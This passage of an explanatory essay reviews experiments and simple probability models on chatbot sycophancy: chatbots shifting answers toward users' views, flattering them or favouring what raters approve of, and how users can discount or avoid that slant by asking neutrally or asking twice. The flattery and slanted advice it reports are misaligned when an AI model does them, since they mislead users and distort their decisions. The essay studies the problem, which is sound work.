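Suppose one user would invest $700 in the stock fund and another would invest $300. The chatbot's best estimate is $500, but it shifts its answer $100 toward each user's view, so it suggests $600 to the first and $400 to the second. If both users expect this shift, they work out that the chatbot's estimate is $500. If they then give that estimate and their own view equal weight, the first will invest $600 and the second $400. The gap between them falls from $400 to $200, as it would have with an impartial chatbot.

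In general, the model gives

change in the gap = w × [2(β − b) − G]

where w is the weight users give to the chatbot's estimate, β is its actual slant, b is the slant they expect, and G is the original gap. (Users don't know β exactly, and the less certain they are about it, the smaller w should be, as with the student's essay marks.) When users' expectations are right on average, the terms for the slant cancel out and only the information affects their decisions. A chatbot that is more slanted than they expect brings them together less and can even push them apart.

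The model fits the main results, since participants would have known the ordinary amount of slant from using products like ChatGPT but would have been surprised by the more sycophantic chatbot. The comparison with 102 other AI models makes this more plausible, because people could have learned what to expect only if the chatbot in the experiment resembled the ones they normally use.

### Users who correct for nothing

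But in the same model, users' decisions can converge even if they don't correct for the slant, so convergence isn't evidence that they do. If the two investors expect no slant, they take the suggestions of $600 and $400 at face value and invest $650 and $350. The gap between them still shrinks from $400 to $300, because the slanted suggestions are closer together than the investors' own views were.

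The next table gives the final gap for different combinations of actual and expected slant.

| Actual slant | Users expect none | Users expect $100 | Users expect $200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $300 | $200 | $100 |
| $200 | $400 | $300 | $200 |
| $300 | $500 | $400 | $300 |

In the experiment, the ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap and the more sycophantic one left it almost unchanged. Naive users would produce that pattern if the slant rose from $100 to $200, and so would users who expect a $100 slant if it rose from $100 to $300. Over-correction can also narrow the gap, and by more, as the top right cell shows. Under the no-drift test, moving away from your first leaning on average would be a sign of over-correction, but only if that leaning was reasonable, and many of these quick leanings probably weren't.

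The published results don't show which of these happened. By a rough calculation, the model reproduces the change in the gap for both chatbots whether users corrected fully for the ordinary slant or not at all. Both versions below assume that the more sycophantic chatbot was twice as slanted as the ordinary one, as its choice of arguments suggests.

| | Full correction for the ordinary slant | No correction |
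|---|---|---|
| Weight on the chatbot's estimate | 21% | 38% |
| Ordinary chatbot's slant (standard deviations) | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| More sycophantic chatbot's slant | 0.85 | 0.47 |
| Change in the gap, ordinary chatbot | −0.22 | −0.22 |
| Change in the gap, more sycophantic chatbot | −0.03 | −0.03 |

Partial correction also fits, with a weight between 21% and 38%. To choose between these versions, we would need to know either how far the slant shifted the chatbot's advice, measured on the same scale as people's choices, or how much weight people gave that advice, but a count of arguments measures neither.

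The model also assumes that the two chatbots differed only in slant. But the more sycophantic one also conveyed less information, so some of the lost convergence may be unrelated to whether users expected the slant.

### Do frequent users correct better?

The experiment's best evidence that users correct for the slant comes from people who used AI tools at least once a week. With the ordinary chatbot, the gap between frequent users of opposite leanings narrowed by 0.29 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for everyone else. Conlon and Schwardmann note that their model predicts this if less frequent users are more naive about the slant.

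The results for the more sycophantic chatbot don't fit that explanation. In the investment table, users who expect $100 more slant end up $100 closer together in every row. So if frequent users converged more because they expected more slant, they should have converged more with both chatbots, and by about the same amount. But with the more sycophantic one, the figures were nearly the same, 0.04 for frequent users and 0.01 for the others. The mismatch with the model is roughly calculated to be more than two standard errors, so it is unlikely to be chance.

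A simpler explanation is that frequent users give chatbots' advice more weight. Because w multiplies everything in the square brackets, a larger w increases convergence when the chatbot's advice brings people together, but makes almost no difference when the slant and the information roughly cancel out, as they did for the more sycophantic chatbot. Frequent users also rated their conversations 0.43 standard deviations more useful, as you would expect if they trust chatbots more. If this explanation is right, their advantage came from trusting a chatbot whose advice was worth following, and they would be more vulnerable than other people to a chatbot slanted enough to do harm.

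Knowing about sycophancy didn't clearly help either. With the ordinary chatbot, participants who named sycophancy as a downside of AI converged by almost the same amount as those who didn't (0.22 in one group and 0.21 in the other). This is a crude test, because someone can name a problem without knowing how large it is or thinking of it during a conversation about coffee prices.

Conlon and Schwardmann also checked whether users gave different weight to arguments on each side. Each extra argument for the user's leaning was associated with a gap 0.32 standard deviations wider, and each extra argument against it with a gap 0.24 narrower. Users who discounted agreement and took disagreement seriously, as the fasting example recommends, should show the opposite imbalance. However, the difference could be due to chance, and causation may run partly in the other direction, since users who were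 already determined may have drawn more supporting arguments out of the chatbot. The result is also consistent with users subtracting a fixed amount, which would lower the total without changing how much each extra argument counts.

### The missing measurement

The experiment measured people's leanings, choices, confidence, predictions of others' choices, and ratings of the chatbot's usefulness. It did not measure how slanted they expected the chatbot to be, which is the quantity b that the explanation depends on.

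Before the conversation, researchers could ask a participant leaning toward the stock fund to guess how many of the chatbot's next ten arguments will favour it, and how many would have done so if she had leaned the other way. They could pay a bonus for accuracy. If the typical guesses were close to the true figures, users would at least have the knowledge they need to correct for the slant.

Users might know about the slant and still fail to correct for it, as most of Enke's participants did when they knew exactly how a computer was selecting numbers. A stronger test would give two groups the same supportive reply and truthfully tell one group that the chatbot wrote it without knowing which way they were leaning. That makes the reply better evidence, so users who correct for the slant should move further toward their leaning in that group, while naive users should move by the same amount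 in both groups.

According to LaMontagne's *AI Sycophancy*, Sinan Aral, Raphaël Raux and Rui Zuo at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology are still running a study that varies how far a chatbot shifts its factual answers toward the user's beliefs and, separately, how flattering it sounds. They also ask users how much of the sycophancy they recognise. Comparing users' answers with how far the chatbot sways them should show whether those who see more of the slant also discount it more.

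### Guessing a hidden rule

An ordinary chatbot looks much more harmful in the number game that Batista and Griffiths ran with 557 people. Participants tried to guess the rule behind 2-4-6, which was that all three numbers are even. They guessed three times, with a new example from GPT-5.1 between guesses, and rated their confidence from 0 to 100 each time. Nobody told them how the chatbot chose its examples.

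| How the chatbot chose its examples | Found the rule | Change in confidence (points) |
|---|---|---|
| At random, ignoring the user's guess | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the user's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the user's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instruction (ordinary chatbot) | 5.9% | +5.4 |

A fifth chatbot had instructions to praise the user's thinking but none about choosing examples, and 11.8% of its users found the rule. So praise did no obvious harm beyond what the ordinary chatbot did. This agrees with Conlon and Schwardmann's finding that the balance of arguments predicted people's choices better than flattery did.

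To see why examples that fit a user's guess mislead, take a user who is 50% confident that the rule is "even numbers that go up by two" and gives the other 50% to "any even numbers". The chatbot shows her 8-10-12. Suppose only one in 20 random sets of even numbers goes up by two. If she thinks the chatbot picked its example at random from those that obey the rule, 8-10-12 is 20 times as likely under her guess as under the alternative. Her confidence in her guess should rise to 95%, and to above 99% after a second such example.

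But the chatbot picked 8-10-12 because of her guess. It would have shown her something similar whichever rule was true, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and she should stay at 50%, however many such examples she sees. With random examples, she would soon have seen something like 14-2-38, which doesn't fit her guess.

A user who knew how the chatbot chose its examples would avoid the false confidence, but she still wouldn't find the rule, because the numbers that could have shown her the mistake never appeared. The low discovery rates therefore don't show how well people discounted the examples. The changes in confidence are more relevant. Two chatbots raised confidence, but only modestly, which could mean that some users were cautious about the examples or that they had little room to become surer. People in the random group must have started at about 57 or higher on average, since their confidence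 fell by about that much.

Batista and Griffiths call the ordinary chatbot statistically equivalent to the one that fitted its examples to the user's guess. But their test allowed a difference of up to 11.9 percentage points in discovery rates, twice the ordinary chatbot's rate, so it could have missed a large relative difference. They also can't tell why the ordinary chatbot behaved as it did. Approval training is one possible cause, but the model may also have treated a request for help with a guess as a request to illustrate it.

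### Better than nothing, worse than impartial

The two experiments conflict less than they seem to, because they compared the ordinary chatbot with different alternatives. Conlon and Schwardmann compared it with no chatbot and did not test an impartial one. Batista and Griffiths compared it with a chatbot that ignored the user's guess, and had no group that worked without a chatbot. A slanted chatbot can be more useful than none but much less useful than an impartial one, as it is for the rational reader in the fasting example.

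Conlon and Schwardmann's figures are consistent with this. If convergence changes linearly with the share of supportive arguments, a chatbot with evenly balanced arguments would have narrowed the gap by about 0.36 standard deviations instead of 0.22. This is a rough guess from only two chatbots, but it suggests the ordinary slant may have removed about two fifths of the convergence that balanced advice would have produced.

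The chatbots in the two experiments also gave users different kinds of help. In the decision experiment, 38% of the ordinary chatbot's arguments went against the user's leaning, and users could judge each argument on its merits, whatever the reason for including it. A reminder that a stock fund can lose money, for example, is true whether or not the chatbot was trying to please the user. But in the number game, an example like 8-10-12 supports a guess only if the chatbot might have shown something else, so taking the examples at face value does much more harm.

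People may also have been more likely to expect the slant in one experiment than in the other. Many users know that a chatbot will probably support an opinion they voice, but few would suspect that the examples in a guessing game depend on what they just guessed. So the same person could correct well in one experiment and not at all in the other.

An experiment could test how much of the conflict comes from the choice of comparison by giving each task to people working alone, people using an ordinary chatbot and people using an impartial one. If the ordinary chatbot helped with decisions but people still did worse at the number game with it than alone, the cause would have to be the kind of help it gave or what people expected from it.

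## How does the discount work on political and moral questions?

On political and moral questions, users seldom get feedback that shows how slanted a chatbot's reply was. People also tend to have strong views on these questions, and they disagree about which values matter most.

The discount still applies to the factual claims in a reply. An answer about the death penalty may include a claim about whether executions deter murder, which has a likelihood ratio like any other claim. The answer's value judgment is harder to discount this way, because there may be no fact for it to match. Researchers therefore tend to compare such judgments with a substitute, such as the view of most people or most experts.

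A substitute makes rough calculations possible. Cheng and colleagues gave 11 chatbots posts by Reddit users who had described a dispute and whom other users had judged to be in the wrong. The chatbots took the poster's side 51% of the time. Suppose a user thinks Reddit is equally likely to side with her or against her. Even if chatbots supported everyone Reddit sided with, their support would be only about twice as likely when she was in the right, so it should raise her 50% to no more than 66%. Criticism would be worth much more. If chatbots supported 95% of the people Reddit sided with, criticism should lower her 50% to about 9%. (These were models from 2025, and Reddit can be wrong.)

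### When the two slants pull apart

On political questions, chatbots lean toward the individual user's views. Agência FAPESP describes a Brazilian test in which 21 models answered with no information about the user's politics, then for a left-wing user and a right-wing one. All of them shifted their answers toward the user's side, by varying amounts. This slant may grow with use, since Penn State reports that chatbots storing details about a user can become more likely to agree with her in long conversations.

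The slant toward what raters generally approve of can work for one user and against another. Suppose a chatbot agrees with the user regardless of the evidence in 30% of cases, gives the answer raters like in another 30%, and reports its evidence in the remaining 40%. That evidence is right 80% of the time. Two users with opposite views both start at 50%.

| The user's view | Correct belief after agreement | Correct belief after disagreement |
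|---|---|---|
| The one raters like | 57.5% | 20% |
| The one raters dislike | 62% | 38% |

If raters like a user's view, flattery and the raters' taste both push the chatbot to agree with her, so she should interpret its answers exactly as in the fasting example. A user whose view raters dislike gets some agreement that is only flattery and some disagreement that only reflects the raters' taste. She should discount both equally, so blanket distrust, which was a mistake in the fasting example, is correct for her.

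To know which row of the table applies to her, a user has to know which way the general slant runs.

### Which way do people think chatbots lean?

Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall had 10,007 Americans compare pairs of answers from 24 models to 30 political questions. Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models leaned toward Democratic views, according to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025). Harrison (2025) reports in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* that Republicans saw a stronger lean than Democrats did, and that Republicans saw a lean in the models of all eight companies tested, while Democrats saw one in the models of seven.

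When the three researchers repeated the exercise with models released by late summer 2025, Democrats still saw a left-wing lean in three of the five major models, Hall reports in *AI's Political Architecture*. Each party rated answers slanted its own way higher than the other party did, but both rated answers they considered unslanted highest. That preference may be partly circular, since readers may call an answer unslanted because they like it. But when the researchers instructed models to be neutral, users saw less slant and rated the answers higher, which suggests that the preference is partly real.

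So American Republicans are more likely than Democrats to be in the second row of the table. But these judgements don't show that approval training caused the lean, which could also come from the text a model learned from. They don't show its true size either. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, a post on the forum LessWrong, shows how much the measured size depends on the test. When its author reran a Washington Post test of ChatGPT without the 30-word limit on answers, the share of answers that gave only left-leaning arguments fell to 62%. It fell to 34% without any of the test's standing instructions.

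### Chatbots that agree and chatbots that argue

Rating a stranger's answers for slant is easier than judging a chatbot that has just taken your side. Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, studied the harder case in three experiments with 3,285 people.

*Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the experiments. In the first, 1,083 Americans discussed gun control with GPT-4o. Some used a version instructed to affirm their perspective, some used one instructed to question it, and some used the model without instructions. A control group talked about cats and dogs. The second experiment, with 1,019 people, used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

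*What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that a chatbot that agreed with people made their attitudes 2.68 points more extreme and 4.04 points more certain. A disagreeable chatbot made their attitudes 2.28 points less extreme than the control group's, and also less certain. People enjoyed the agreeing chatbots more and tended to choose them over the disagreeable ones.

Participants also considered the agreeing chatbots unbiased and the disagreeing ones highly biased. They were right about the disagreeing chatbots, which had instructions to challenge them whatever they thought, but they missed that the agreeing ones were just as one-sided.

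Yet the chatbot they called biased shifted their views about as much as the one they called unbiased. If people had dismissed it, its effect should have been much smaller. They also didn't give its disagreement extra weight. With the fasting chatbot, a user who is 80% sure should become only 84% sure after it agrees but drop to 50% after it disagrees. The comparison is loose, because views on gun control aren't probabilities and people near the end of the scale had little room to become more extreme, but nothing in the results resembles that imbalance.

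The third experiment, with 1,183 people and models from three companies, separated the effect of facts from that of validation. When the chatbots supplied facts, people ended up more extreme with the agreeing version than with the disagreeable one. When the chatbots only validated or objected, this difference didn't appear. Validation accounted for people's enjoyment, so a user who ignored the compliments would still be exposed to the facts that change her views.

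### What about chatbots nobody told to agree?

The main findings of this research concern chatbots instructed to agree, though summaries often refer simply to "sycophantic AI". Iyer reports that GPT-4o without instructions did not significantly increase extremity, although Rathje and colleagues had predicted it would.

Iyer takes this to mean that the ordinary model wasn't being sycophantic, but there are other possible explanations. The model may have leaned toward users' views while giving them enough opposing information to offset the effect, as Conlon and Schwardmann's ordinary chatbot apparently did. Users may have discounted its support, or the effect may have been too small to detect.

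Semafor's *AI flattery makes you meaner, study finds* (2026) mentions an argument by the Financial Times' data editor that chatbots tend to draw people toward mainstream and expert opinion. This is compatible with the Brazilian finding that every model leans toward the user, because a chatbot can lean toward a user with extreme views and still be more moderate than she is.

### Chatbots from the other side

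Some experiments give a chatbot a fixed political position instead of having it follow the user's. In an early example, *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), 1,506 people wrote about whether social media is good for society. A writing assistant that favoured one answer changed what people wrote and what they said they believed afterwards.

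In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), Fisher, Feng and colleagues tested whether people resist a slant against their own politics. They assigned 299 Democrats and Republicans to a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5 without mentioning bias. One task covered obscure issues such as covenant marriage, which is harder to dissolve than ordinary marriage. In the other, participants acted as a mayor dividing spare money among education, welfare, public safety and veterans.

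People often moved toward the chatbot's position even when it opposed their party's. After talking to the conservative chatbot, Democrats cut education's share of the budget by 5.7 percentage points and raised veterans' share by 5.5. After talking to the liberal one, Republicans cut public safety by 6.6 points and raised education by 5.0. According to the paper's discussion section, people shifted even more with a chatbot on their own side, but in its budget results both parties changed most with the opposing one. People who already agree with a chatbot have less room to move toward it.

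Of the participants who used a slanted chatbot, 54% said afterwards that it was probably or definitely biased. Fisher and colleagues report that noticing the bias didn't protect people from it, whereas knowing about AI protected them a little, but their analysis can't establish either claim. If everyone who noticed the bias resisted it completely, they would end up more conservative than other users of the liberal chatbot and more liberal than other users of the conservative one. The regression estimated a single effect of noticing across all the chatbots, so these opposite differences would tend to cancel out.

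The result for AI knowledge has the same flaw. The clearest sign that knowledge protected people was that Democrats who rated theirs highly moved in a more liberal direction on two conservative-leaning issues. But the regression shows this shift on average across the three chatbots, so it doesn't show that these Democrats responded less to the slant. Fisher and colleagues caution that the finding is only a hypothesis for further study, and that they may have had too few participants to detect an effect of noticing the slant.

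A smaller experiment, with 83 participants, also found that opposition can be persuasive. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), 59% of people changed their opinion after talking to a chatbot that always disagreed, compared with 31% for a balanced one and 33% for one that reinforced their view. Only the difference between the opposing and balanced chatbots was statistically significant.

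### Do people discount in the wrong direction?

Research on the bias blind spot predicts that users will suspect a chatbot of bias when it disagrees with them but not when it agrees. Rathje and colleagues' bias ratings fit this prediction.

The evidence supports this for what people say about chatbots, at least when the chatbot is responding to their own opinion. The support is weaker when people compare answers that weren't written for anyone in particular, since Democrats noticed a lean toward their own side. The evidence on whether chatbots change people's minds is mostly against it. In these experiments, chatbots that opposed people's views changed their minds at least about as much as chatbots that agreed with them.

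Suspecting a chatbot of hostility when it disagrees isn't necessarily irrational either. Suppose a user is 90% sure of her view and thinks a chatbot is equally likely to be impartial and right 80% of the time, or hostile to her side and certain to disagree. If it disagrees, her probability that it is hostile should rise from 50% to 79%. For someone with no opinion, the same answer should raise that probability only to 67%. Confident people therefore have more reason to see disagreement as bias, if the bias they have in mind is hostility. If the alternative to an impartial chatbot were a flatterer that always agrees, the same disagreement would prove the chatbot impartial. People's mistake may therefore be less in how they reason than in which kind of bias they imagine.

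DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, tested how believing that an AI is politically biased affects its ability to persuade. They recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. Some Republicans first read that ChatGPT's training data leaned left, and some Democrats read that it leaned right. The strongest version of this message added details and a photograph linking OpenAI's chief executive to the other party. ChatGPT, instructed to stay truthful, then tried to talk each participant out of the belief.

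Without a warning, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. With the strongest warning, it fell by 0.86 points, so the warning reduced persuasion by 28% (confidence interval 16% to 40%). The share of people who completely reversed their view fell from 34% to 22%. A general notice that AI systems may be biased had no detectable effect.

Unlike most experiments on warnings, this one had a benchmark for accuracy. If the economists are right, the partisan warnings left people further from the truth. The warnings also seem to have made people distrust the source without considering which way it leaned. For example, a Republican who believes that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing might read that ChatGPT leans left, then see it argue against rent control. If it does lean left, that argument deserves more trust, just as readers gave more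 weight to a left-leaning newspaper's endorsement of a Republican. But the warnings reduced persuasion even in cases like this, where people's mistaken beliefs went against their own party's position.

No group in this experiment read that the chatbot was biased toward their own side, so the experiment can't show whether people would discount agreement as readily as disagreement. Marvel and Ju came closer to testing this by warning people about agreement in political discussions, but the warnings didn't reduce overconfidence.

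Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test of unexpected disagreement in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*. They had 1,983 Americans discuss an issue of their choice with a chatbot that presented itself as a Democrat or a Republican and either agreed or disagreed with them. Disagreement from a member of one's own party should be relatively credible, because partisanship doesn't explain it. But neither this version of the chatbot nor any other had a detectable effect on people's own positions.

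Participants whose own-party chatbot disagreed with them placed their party's members 5.4 points further from their own position than participants whose own-party chatbot agreed. This was the only difference still detectable a month later. The chatbot's disagreement was not evidence of what real party members thought, because the experimenters had assigned it at random. As with the essays about Castro, people seem to have inferred a real attitude from a position somebody else had chosen.

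### What can a reader learn from a balanced answer?

A chatbot can also avoid taking sides. OpenAI wants ChatGPT to present different viewpoints without appearing to share the user's framing, according to *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views*, and it used one of its own models to grade the answers. Harrison reports that people trusted neutrally worded answers more, and that these answers contained more words like "complex" and "balance". Approval training may therefore favor a balanced answer whatever the evidence.

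Suppose a user thinks there is a 50% chance that the evidence on some factual question is evenly mixed, a 40% chance that it clearly supports her view and a 10% chance that it clearly opposes it. If mixed evidence would leave her at 50% and clear evidence would make her certain, she should now be 65% confident in her view. A balanced answer from an impartial chatbot, which gives such answers only when the evidence is mixed, should lower her confidence to 50%. But if raters' preference for balance has trained the chatbot to also give balanced answers in 60% of cases where the evidence is clear, her confidence should fall only to 61%. If she still takes the answer as proof that the evidence is evenly mixed, she has not discounted it enough.

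In an extreme example from February 2024, a user asked Gemini whether Elon Musk's memes or Hitler had harmed society more. According to Hall, it answered that both were bad and left the choice to the user. Google quickly fixed that answer. Hall argues that chatbots should lay out competing views when the evidence is mixed or values conflict, and say so plainly when the evidence is overwhelming. A user who can't tell which kind of question she has asked won't know whether a balanced answer is justified.

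If she has already voiced an opinion, how she should read a balanced reply depends on the chatbot's slant. A chatbot that mainly flatters its user would have agreed with her, so a balanced reply from it is mild disagreement, which she should take seriously. A chatbot trained mainly to sound even-handed would have given a balanced answer anyway, so she should hardly change her mind.

On questions of value, a balanced answer can be useful even if it doesn't show who is right. Harrison describes an answer on the death penalty that users saw as left-leaning. It argued for abolition without mentioning victims' families or deterrence, both of which a balanced answer could have raised. But somebody still has to decide which positions count as the two sides, and Harrison notes that neutrality can reinforce the status quo.

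In Fisher and colleagues' experiment, even a neutral chatbot moved both Democrats and Republicans toward the liberal position on apartment zoning and a wildlife-trafficking law. The participants may have learned something that would persuade anyone, or the chatbot may have had a slant that neither they nor the experimenters recognised.

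## What makes the discount more accurate?

A user can get closer to the correct discount by learning what kinds of mistakes a chatbot makes. She can also reduce the discount she needs by wording her question so the chatbot has less to agree with, or by using a model that its developer has made less sycophantic.

### Feedback on past errors

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people learn how reliable a chatbot is. In one experiment, students answered reasoning questions and then discussed five of them with a chatbot. On the first four, the chatbot argued either for the right answer every time or for the wrong one every time. On the fifth, which the student had answered correctly with 95% confidence on average, it always argued for the wrong answer. Only some students were told the correct answer after each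 conversation.

The table shows how many gave up their correct answer to the fifth question.

| Chatbot's record on the first four questions | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All right | 67% | 38% |
| All wrong | 21% | 48% |

Without feedback, the chatbot with the bad record was at least as persuasive as the one with the good record, though the difference could be chance. With feedback, students trusted the bad one much less. But feedback also made them trust the good one more, and the good one then persuaded two thirds of them to abandon a correct answer. Their trust was reasonable, since it had been right four times out of four. Similarly, a user may trust a chatbot on contested questions because it has a good record on ones she can check, even though the slant could be larger on the contested ones.

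The students also learned only how accurate the chatbot was overall. However accurate it was, it agreed with them on two of the first four questions and disagreed on two, so they couldn't learn to trust its agreement less than its disagreement. To learn that, a user would have to track its accuracy separately for agreements and disagreements, which would take a while. If the user in the fasting example checked 50 replies, about 40 would be agreements and 10 would be disagreements. Her estimate of the chatbot's accuracy would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points for agreements and 25 for disagreements.

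Feedback can also fail after people receive it. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) distinguishes cases where people don't change their stated belief about an AI, change it too little, or change it but rely on the AI as much as before. Something like the last case occurred in another of Jones and colleagues' experiments, even without feedback. Students correctly said that the reliable chatbot had made fewer errors than the others, but still followed all of them about 90% of the time on the final question.

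### Telling users the error rate

If users can't collect feedback themselves, a developer could tell them how often the AI is wrong. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026), 175 university students classified tissue samples for an invented disease with an AI's help. The AI was wrong about every sample of one particular type and right about all the others. Some students read that 20% of its recommendations were wrong, some that 80% were correct, and some got no figure.

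In the second half of the task, students who had read "20% wrong" followed the AI's mistakes less often than those given no figure. Those who had read "80% correct" fell in between and didn't differ significantly from either group. So the experiment doesn't show that the negative wording works better than the positive, though Vicente and Matute recommend it.

The students who were given no figure later gave the best estimate of the AI's error rate (22%, when the true rate was 17%), but they had made the most errors. The figure seems to have helped by making people more careful, since it didn't make their estimates more accurate. In a third experiment, people who had read a general warning still made more errors with the AI than people who worked without it.

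An overall error rate is also the wrong figure for correcting a slant, because it combines agreement and disagreement, which deserve different weights. A more useful label for the fasting chatbot would show that it agrees with 92% of users who are right and 68% of users who are wrong. A user could work out the correct discount for agreement from those two numbers.

Few people would do that calculation. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) doubts that ordinary users can interpret benchmark scores at all, and suggests simpler reports on how a model is likely to behave.

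### Considering the opposite

People can correct for one-sided evidence by deliberately thinking about the other side. *Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) tested this in two experiments, one on how people judge new evidence about social issues and one on how they check their impressions of someone's personality. In both, getting people to consider the opposite possibility reduced bias more than telling them to be fair and unbiased did.

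The technique also helps with numbers. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer showed in 2000 that experts were less influenced by a suggested value after listing arguments against it. A student whose chatbot gave her essay an 88 could similarly list reasons why the mark might be too high.

This should work best against omissions, because it brings to mind what the chatbot left out. The on-screen reminder that halved the error in Enke's number task worked in a similar way. But a user can only supply arguments she can think of, and the exercise doesn't show her how large the slant is. None of these older experiments involved chatbots.

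### Lessons about AI

Short lessons have mixed results. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025), 36 Estonian high-school students solved eight maths puzzles with ChatGPT's recommendations, half of which were wrong. About half the students first spent around four minutes reading about how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it. The others read only a brief general introduction.

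| | Lesson | Introduction only |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted wrong recommendations | 49% | 56% |
| Rejected correct recommendations | 37% | 19% |

Only the increase in rejecting correct recommendations was statistically significant. Overall, students who had read the lesson correctly chose whether to follow ChatGPT 57% of the time, compared with 62% for the others. The lesson seems to have made them more suspicious without making them better at finding mistakes. But the study had so few students that the true effect on accepting wrong advice could be anything from a fall of about 27 points to a rise of 13.

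Puppart and Aru cite a 2023 experiment by Morrill and Noetel in which a five-minute text reduced both kinds of error, but the experiment didn't use a language model. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that AI-literacy teaching improved how students managed their use of a language model in a science task. These results concern the use of AI in general, so they don't show whether a lesson can teach people to discount an AI's agreement.

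### Asking without revealing a view

Users can often avoid much of the slant toward their own opinion by keeping that opinion out of the prompt. Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (*Ask Don't Tell*, 2026) wrote 40 debatable questions, such as whether couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds, and turned each into ten statements for or against the same claim. They sent the questions and statements to GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and had two language models score the answers for sycophancy.

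Questions drew almost no sycophancy, while responses to statements scored 24 percentage points higher on the sycophancy scale. The table converts the published coefficients into odds ratios, so a figure of 2 means that the change doubles the odds of a response scoring above any given level of sycophancy.

| Change | Effect on the odds |
|---|---|
| Making a statement instead of asking a question | × 34 |
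| "I believe" or "the user believes" instead of a plain statement | × 2.4 |
| "Convinced" instead of "believe" | × 1.1 |
| "I" instead of "the user" | × 1.2 |
| Telling the model not to be sycophantic | × 0.54 |
| Telling the model to rephrase the statement as a question first | × 0.38 |
| Having a separate model rephrase it first | × 0.19 |

The first figure probably overstates the benefit, because the scoring included excessive agreement and matching the user's preferences, and a neutral question gives a model little to agree with. The questions also had no clear right answers, so the experiment can't show that the less sycophantic replies were more accurate. Still, the UK AI Security Institute's *Ask Don't Tell*, a summary of the same research, sensibly recommends asking "Is X true?" instead of writing "I believe X is true", which takes no extra effort.

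Phrasing a prompt as a question isn't enough if it still reveals the user's view. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, asked 106 models about everyday choices such as a cat's name. Adding "I've settled on Luna" before the question "Is it the better choice?" increased agreement by 24 points on average, and agreement rose in 105 of the models. On political topics, word choice can also reveal a view, as when someone asks whether the "death tax" is fair instead of calling it the inheritance tax.

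Leaving out an opinion is more reliable than sounding less sure of it, because the effect of doubt varied between two tests. In *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026) found that on factual questions, opinions stated with doubt influenced models least. The most harmful wording was "we think", which lowered accuracy to 28% when the suggested answer was wrong, 29 points below asking the question alone. But in Parikh's test, "Luna is the better choice, maybe?" got 27 points more agreement than the same sentence ending in "right?". Part of that gap may be because a model can honestly agree that either name might be better.

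### Asking twice

If a user can't tell whether her wording reveals her view, she can ask in two separate conversations, stating opposite views. Suppose the fasting chatbot, which agrees automatically 60% of the time and whose evidence is right 80% of the time, has the same evidence in both conversations. She says in one that fasting works better than ordinary dieting, and in the other that it doesn't.

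In one of the two conversations, her stated view matches the evidence, so the chatbot agrees whether or not it is flattering her. In the other, it agrees only if it is flattering her, which it does 60% of the time. This is true whichever way the evidence points.

| Chatbot's replies | Probability if fasting works better | Probability if it doesn't | Likelihood ratio | Her belief, starting from 50% |
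|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sides with her both times | 60% | 60% | 1 | 50% |
| Says both times that fasting works better | 32% | 8% | 4 | 80% |
| Says both times that it doesn't | 8% | 32% | 1/4 | 20% |

She learns nothing about fasting if the chatbot sides with her both times, but if it gives the same verdict both times, she can trust that verdict as much as an impartial chatbot's. She doesn't need to know how often it flatters her, because the likelihood ratios would be the same whether it did so 20% or 90% of the time. A higher rate would only lower her chance of getting a useful result.

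Her average squared error falls to 0.214, from 0.228 for someone who asks once and discounts correctly. A neutral question would lower it to 0.160 if it really removed the slant. Asking twice can also help when the verdicts conflict, since the two replies may give her good arguments for each side that she wouldn't have seen in just one.

She should count two matching verdicts as one, because both rest on the same evidence. The ratio is then 4 rather than 16, and she should be 80% confident rather than 94%.

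Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, used this method on the small open model Llama-3-8B. The model seems to have had a stable preference for books over movies, since it agreed 90% of the time that books are better and usually disagreed with the reverse. The 90% agreement alone would look like flattery. On seven of the 25 topics, including cats versus dogs, the model mostly agreed with both sides.

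### When asking twice fails

The method works only if the chatbot treats whichever view she states as her own. If it has stored her real opinion, it may flatter that opinion in both conversations. Suppose it has stored that she favours fasting, and it supports fasting 60% of the time regardless of the evidence or what she now says. Two verdicts for fasting then have a likelihood ratio of only 1.35, so she should be 57.5% confident. If she thinks the test has removed the slant, she will be 80% confident, the same as if she had made no allowance for flattery.

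Stored information about a user can affect a chatbot's answers. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models and found that putting a matching user profile just before the prompt increased inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) found exceptions, including GPT 5.1. A user who wants to ask twice should turn off the chatbot's memory as well as start a new conversation.

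A slant toward what raters in general approve of causes the same failure, and turning off memory won't help. If the chatbot gives the popular answer 60% of the time regardless of the evidence, it will often give that answer twice, and the user may mistake consistency for impartiality. Two matching answers that go against the popular one would still deserve full weight.

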